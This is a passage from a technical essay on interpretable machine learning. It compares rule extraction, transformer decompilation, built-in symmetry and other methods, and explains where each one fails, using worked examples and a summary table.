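Yan and colleagues made a smaller edit with one of their sparse components. After "The opposite of up is", they increased the score of "down" relative to "left" by 0.216, which raised the ratio of their probabilities by about 24%. The edit had smaller side effects on seven unrelated prompts than a LoRA edit that produced the same change. An edit built directly from the model's activity on the prompt had even smaller side effects and required no decomposition.

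### A whole algorithm or a set of parts

Someone with the three-line program can work out the most frequent letter on paper, predict the model's answer for a new text, and explain why length makes no difference. VPD does not explain any behaviour of its language model as completely. Its parts come with descriptions of when they are active, but a person still has to work out what they compute together. However, the parts come from a model trained on ordinary text, and an engineer can use them to find where to make a change.

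Simply decompiling a larger model would not combine these advantages. The programs are readable because their tables have a row and a column for each token, and the sorting task has only about 150 tokens. The language model that the VPD team studied has 50,277 tokens, so a single table of token pairs would have about 2.5 billion entries, nearly 40 times the number of weights in the model. Huang and colleagues suggest that language models may still contain short programs for particular tasks, such as copying, but have not yet tried to extract one.

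## Why success in one domain often fails to carry over

Decompiling a transformer gives a readable program only if the vocabulary is small. Most other methods also depend on a property of the problems their developers chose, such as smooth curves or a known list of steps. On new problems without that property, the method can lose accuracy or produce something nobody can read.

### Prior knowledge has to be true

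A group of results called the no-free-lunch theorems shows that no method can learn from data alone, so developers cannot avoid the risk of building in knowledge. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with someone who predicts every morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only what happened on earlier days. Over three days, there are 2³ = 8 possible histories. A prediction method needs an answer for each of seven situations (one before the first day, two after it and four after the second), so there are 2⁷ = 128 methods. Each method makes zero mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Averaged over the eight histories, all 128 methods are wrong half the time, including the one that always predicts the opposite of yesterday.

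The average counts all eight histories equally, which is a strong assumption. After two tasty days, the third is still as likely to be bad as good, so past days don't help predict the next one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this assumes learning is impossible. They conclude more narrowly that no method can succeed on every problem from data alone, so every method needs some bias. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) likewise links a method's performance to how well it matches the problems it is used on.

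One general bias might still be enough for the problems people care about. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that a preference for simple explanations works on all problems with some structure. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) adds that real problems share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks already suit it. If so, an ordinary network may predict well without domain-specific knowledge. But its weights would still be unreadable, and the designs that make weights readable usually have much narrower biases.

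Marcondes, Simonis and Barrera (2022), in *The Role of Prior Information and Computational Power in Machine Learning*, give a condition for when narrowing the choice of functions improves accuracy:

Δ_bias + Δ′_est < Δ_est

Δ_bias is how much worse the best function in the narrow set is than the best in the wide set. The other two terms measure how far training falls short of the best function in each set, Δ′_est for the narrow set and Δ_est for the wide one. Suppose Δ_bias is 2 percentage points. With 100 examples, training might fall short by 1 point in the narrow set and 6 in the wide one, so narrowing improves the result by 3 points. With 100,000 examples, the shortfalls might be 0 and 0.5, so narrowing makes the result 1.5 points worse. KBANN showed this pattern on splice junctions.

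A test on printed digits shows how much a partly wrong assumption can harm a network. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) compared an ordinary image network with one that must give the same answer when a picture is mirrored or rotated by a quarter turn. This constraint is reasonable for a 0 or an 8, but it forces the network to give the same answer for a 6 and a 9, since each is the other turned upside down.

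| Network | All digits | 6 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.6% | 94.9% | 93.7% | 96.1% |
| With the built-in symmetry | 92.5% | 63.1% | 95.9% | 76.2% |

A formula in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) predicts most of this loss before any training:

accuracy ≤ Σ c_p·p

Here each group consists of pictures that the network can't tell apart, p is the share of a group in its most common class, and c_p is the share of all pictures in groups with that p. For eight of the digits p is 1, and for 6 and 9 it is 0.5, which gives a ceiling of 0.8·1 + 0.2·0.5 = 90%. The network did slightly better, probably because a rotated 9 doesn't look exactly like a 6 in every font. The same symmetry raised accuracy on the 8, which does have that symmetry.

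An assumption can also do harm when no example contradicts it. For example, one class might contain the points (x₁, x₂, x₃) = (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1), and the other (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1). The sign of x₃ separates the classes perfectly. The data don't contradict the assumption that this sign doesn't matter, because flipping it never turns a point into one from the other class. But a model with this assumption built in has to rely on x₁ and x₂. The class depends on whether their signs match, and a weighted sum of the two can classify at most three of the four points correctly.

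When a physical law is built into a network, the training loss also may not reveal a mistake in the law, because a low loss only means that the network nearly satisfies the equation it was trained on. *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks* (2026) trained networks to compute the flow of a fluid in a box with a moving lid. The equation contains the Reynolds number, which compares the fluid's momentum with its viscosity. After 25,000 training steps, networks given the correct value of 400 had an average loss of 0.0075, while networks given an incorrect value of 600 had a lower average loss of 0.0063.

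Measurements can reveal a conflict with the law. If the data give u = 1 but the law requires u = 3, the loss (u − 1)² + (u − 3)² is lowest at u = 2, where it still equals 2 and u matches neither the data nor the law. *On the Role of Consistency Between Physics and Data* (2026) calls such a lower limit on the loss a consistency barrier.

Still, knowledge doesn't have to be exact to be useful. In *Informed Machine Learning with Knowledge Landmarks* (2026), each piece of knowledge describes roughly what output to expect in one region of the inputs. With the regions shifted, the expected outputs shifted or some pieces deleted, the model still beat one trained on data alone in 35 of 36 conditions. The largest shifts in the outputs made the model 19% worse on average than it was with intact knowledge. These errors were random and independent, with an average of zero, so they partly cancel out.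 The error about 6 and 9 always pushes the network the same way, so adding more knowledge with the same flaw would not correct it.

### Knowledge costs effort, and scale may replace it

Even correct prior knowledge may not be worth the work of building it in. Labelling each of Koh and colleagues' bird photographs for every concept would take 1.3 million judgements. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that efforts to build in knowledge tend to lose in the long run. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, summarise the reason: with enough scale, models learn the structure by themselves.

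Google DeepMind's protein-folding systems became a prominent example. If a protein is rotated, its predicted structure should rotate with it. A network f with this property is called equivariant, meaning f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every rotation g. AlphaFold 2 had a part designed to guarantee equivariance, but AlphaFold 3 dropped it (*From thermodynamics to protein design*, 2025). AlphaFold 3 instead trains on randomly rotated and shifted structures, a technique called data augmentation (*A Model-Centric Review of Deep Learning for Protein Design*, 2025). This encourages the symmetry but can't guarantee it. *SimpleFold* (2025) went further and folds proteins with standard transformer blocks, although its inputs come from a language model already trained on proteins.

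Built-in symmetry has done better in controlled comparisons. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary transformer and an equivariant one to predict how rigid objects fall and collide. They used between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per model, and the equivariant transformer had about half the error of the ordinary one at every amount of compute. When data was scarce, augmentation let the ordinary transformer match the equivariant one, but only if it saw the same examples thousands of times.

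The ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error, because its error fell in proportion to 1/C^0.268 as the computation C grew. However, equivariant networks use chips less efficiently, and models with the same operation count could differ tenfold in training time. In the worst case, that would cancel most of the equivariant networks' advantage. The ratio between the fitted errors also shrinks slightly, from 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest. Extrapolated, the curves would cross near 10²⁷ operations, but the uncertainty is large enough that they might never cross.

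Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found an advantage that grows with scale. Their networks, trained on up to 34 million examples, predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. The error falls as a power of computation, and the table gives the exponent.

| How much symmetry the design contains | Exponent | Fall in error from ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| No rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 28% |
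| Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| Distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.255 | 44% |
| More detailed geometric quantities | 0.403 | 60% |

The more symmetric designs also improved faster when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured hours on identical hardware. Adding a penalty for violating the symmetry to the unconstrained design did not change its exponent and made each step take about six times as much computation, so a penalty isn't always an efficient substitute for a constraint.

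These results don't show that AlphaFold 3's developers chose badly. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh could not train ordinary transformers stably on their task, so they compared networks of another type, each small enough for one 40-gigabyte chip. The four designs differ in more than their symmetry, although adding detail within the last design also improved its exponent. In late 2026, *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* still described a trend towards augmentation in large generative models, because it performs about as well as building in symmetry, is simpler and needs less compute. It also notes that these models deal with a limited set of symmetries, which transformers learn easily. Augmentation's success in these models is therefore weak evidence that it would work for knowledge that is harder to learn from examples.

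The dispute is about accuracy, and an equivariant network's weights are about as hard to read as any others. But its outcome affects how much must be sacrificed for readability. If built-in knowledge still helps at scale, a readable design may require no sacrifice. If it doesn't, someone has to want readability enough to accept one, though AI agents that write weights for simple algorithms may make it smaller.

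### A short description in one language can be huge in another

Some problems have a short description that a method can't express. Take 20 yes-or-no inputs, and let the answer be yes when an odd number of them are on. In Python, with the inputs in a list x, this is one line:

```
sum(x) % 2 == 1
```

Identifying when an odd number of 20 inputs are on takes 524,288 if-then rules. Changing any single input changes the answer, so a rule that leaves out an input would cover cases with different answers. Each rule must therefore state all 20 inputs and covers just one combination. Half of the 2²⁰ combinations have an odd number of inputs on, which gives 2¹⁹ rules with 20 conditions each.

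Counting rules are much more compact, since ten are enough ("exactly 1 of the 20", "exactly 3 of the 20", and so on through the odd numbers to 19). A small network can compute the same function with 20 hidden units. The first unit switches on when at least 1 input is on, the second when at least 2 are on, and so on up to 20. Their outgoing weights alternate between 1 and −1, so the output is 1 when an odd number of inputs are on and 0 otherwise. With three inputs on, for example, the first three units are active and the output is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. With four on, it is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0.

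This helps explain why DeepRED failed on the eight-input version. Without the right intermediate steps, each of the 128 rules covers only one combination, so the rest can't be inferred from the quarter of the combinations that González and colleagues used for extraction. Not every system can recover the one-line Python version either, since Huang and colleagues could not decompile a transformer trained on this problem.

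The length of a description therefore depends on the language it is written in as well as on the network. If an extractor returns thousands of rules, the network may be complicated, or it may have learned something simple that this kind of rule expresses badly. Extracting again in a second language, such as counting rules or a program, is a sensible check.

### What the hardness results prove

Even when a short description exists, finding or checking it can take too long. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) proved that deciding whether a rule holds for every input of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A single counterexample refutes a rule and is quick to check. But no method can quickly confirm every true rule unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

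The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. For the puzzle "(x or y) and (not x or not y)", one unit, c₁, outputs 1 if the first bracket is true, another, c₂, does the same for the second bracket, and the network returns σ(c₁ + c₂ − 1). The output is 1 when x is true and y is false, because both brackets are true, and 0 when x and y are both true, because the second bracket is false. The rule "the output always stays below 1" is true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast way to check rules would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, including those with thousands of brackets of three terms each.

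M-of-N rules are just as hard to check, and so are rules such as "an approved applicant stays approved when income rises". A network with non-negative weights guarantees the second kind of rule by design, so no search is needed.

Mostefa Golea showed in 1996 that finding the shortest set of if-then rules equivalent to a network is hard in the worst case. In 2020, Pablo Barceló and colleagues compared types of model by asking how few inputs one must change to alter an answer. This is easy with a single layer of weights, because one can change the inputs in order of their effect, largest first, until the answer flips. In the five-input network with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9, the total is 5 when only the first three inputs are on, so switching off the input with weight 6 is enough. With several layers the question is NP-complete, because the effect of one input depends on the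 others. Federico Adolfi and colleagues proved in 2024 that many versions of the search for a smallest circuit are also hard.

All these results are about the worst case. They rule out a method that is fast on every network, including networks built to encode a puzzle, but they don't show that trained networks are as hard to describe as those. Prophecy proved one rule about digits within seconds and ran out of time on another, so real networks seem to include both easy and hard cases. Many users also need only a description short enough to read, which doesn't have to be the shortest.

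Finding and checking rules is computationally hard, and a faster search would help with that, but no amount of computation will reduce the number of rules needed for 20 inputs below 524,288.

### Rules need inputs that mean something

The meaning of an extracted rule depends on the columns of the data. In *Extraction of Symbolic Rules from Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), one rule predicts a negative diabetes test if plasma glucose is at most 0.64 and age is at most 0.69. These numbers have evidently been rescaled, so a doctor would have to convert them before checking the limits against medical knowledge.

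A person can't check a rule that limits the brightness of one pixel, because that pixel may show a beak in one photograph and sky in the next. Even moving the camera slightly changes which part of the bird it records. But in a table of patient data, the glucose column holds glucose for every patient. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, describe this as the difference between local representations, in which each number has its own meaning, and distributed ones, in which a number means little without the numbers around it.

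Text falls between tables and photographs in how much each input means by itself. A token such as "import" has meaning on its own, which makes a decompiled program readable, but the role of a quotation mark depends on what came before it.

Concept bottlenecks and rules over image filters turn pixels into named quantities before making a prediction, but the network that computes those quantities is still hard to interpret. If the unit for "bone spur" also encodes other information about the knee, a rule about bone spurs is much less trustworthy than a rule about measured glucose, even though it looks just as clear.

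### Researchers test methods where they are likely to work

Rule extraction is less general than the published record makes it look. Most of the methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed handle no more than three hidden layers. Ciatto and colleagues examined 132 methods, including some from that review, and found that the vast majority were built for tables of numbers or categories. They found none for networks that learn without labelled answers or by trial and error. Only 27 of the 132 came with software that runs, and ten of those were reusable libraries, so trying an old method on a new kind of problem often means programming it from scratch.

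Individual papers show that the tests have changed little, although neither review counts how often each dataset appears. Many papers use small tables from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine. *REx* (2010) used four datasets with 699, 150, 14 and 11 examples. Its rules were 100% accurate on the two smallest, but it needed four rules for the 11 examples, so its perfect score there means very little. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) used the Irvine collection and networks with at most two hidden layers. *CORTEX* (2025) compared six methods on networks with one or two hidden layers, and in 2026 Kodavanti and colleagues took their three medical tables from the Irvine collection.

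The choice of networks can narrow a test further. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) reports results for five networks with 32 to 128 hidden units, selected because their accuracy was above 90%. The extracted rules were right in 92.6% to 94% of cases, compared with 84.4% for a decision tree trained on the data. These results don't show how well the method works on a network that learned its task badly, which is when an explanation would be most useful.

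A network with nine inputs, one hidden layer of 128 units and two outputs has 1,538 parameters. The language model that VPD decomposed has about 44,000 times as many, and commercial language models are far larger still.

Anyone can repeat a test on a small public table, and on very small problems it is possible to check every input. Hospitals and banks also keep much of their data in tables, so these results are relevant to some of the people who most want readable rules. But they are weak evidence that rule extraction would work on an image network or a language model.

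Other kinds of methods have also had favourable tests. KANs looked best on mathematical formulas, TREPAN's developers picked tasks on which networks beat ordinary trees, and OpenAI chose three circuits that looked simple. It is reasonable to start where a method has a good chance of working, but a mistake to treat the first success as typical.

The table lists the assumption each method depends on and a case where it fails. Most of the failures were measured, but a few, such as the one about drug doses, are inferred from the assumption.

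| Method | What it needs | Where that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Additive models | Inputs act separately or in pairs | Photographs, where objects are patterns of many pixels |
| Equation-learning networks | The right operations are available | Enzyme rates, without a division unit |
| Kolmogorov-Arnold networks | Smooth relationships | Photographs with sharp edges |
| Known equations with one learned term | Correct known terms and no missing influences | Animal populations affected by an unrecorded species |
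| Built-in symmetry | The symmetry holds for every class | Telling 6 from 9 |
| KBANN | Mostly correct rules and few examples | Splice junctions with plenty of examples |
| Non-negative weights | Raising an input never lowers the output | Drug doses, where too much does harm |
| Physics penalties | A correct law and a solution that training can find | High-frequency sound in molten metal |
| Rule penalties | New cases resemble the training cases | Loan applicants unlike any in the records |
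| Weight-sparse transformers | Computation to spare | Large commercial language models |
| Pruned circuits | Parts work as they do in the full model | Pronouns in short stories |
| Concept bottlenecks | A complete list of labelled concepts | Predicting the next word |
| Neural module networks | A known division of the task that the modules keep to | Questions about pictures, with feedback only on answers |
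| Compiled or agent-written weights | An algorithm that someone can write down | Detecting paraphrases |
| Transformer Programs | Mixed choices still work when only one option remains | Adding numbers |
| Łukasiewicz networks | A simple logical formula fits the data | Diagnosing heart disease |
| Subset and M-of-N | Units that act as switches | Deep networks trained from random weights |
| DeepRED and ECLAIRE | Short decision trees describe the layers | Recognising letters |
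| Prophecy | Enough examples to rule out chance patterns | CLIP's mistakes, with about 350 training images |
| TREPAN and evolved rules | Test inputs like those that matter later | Patients with extreme measurements |
| Automata from queries | The network behaves like a small automaton | Recognising email addresses |
| Decompiling to RASP | Fixed divisors and a small vocabulary | Brackets nested three deep, and ordinary text |
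| VPD | Unneeded parts stay harmless in any combination | Ordinary text, under a long adversarial search |
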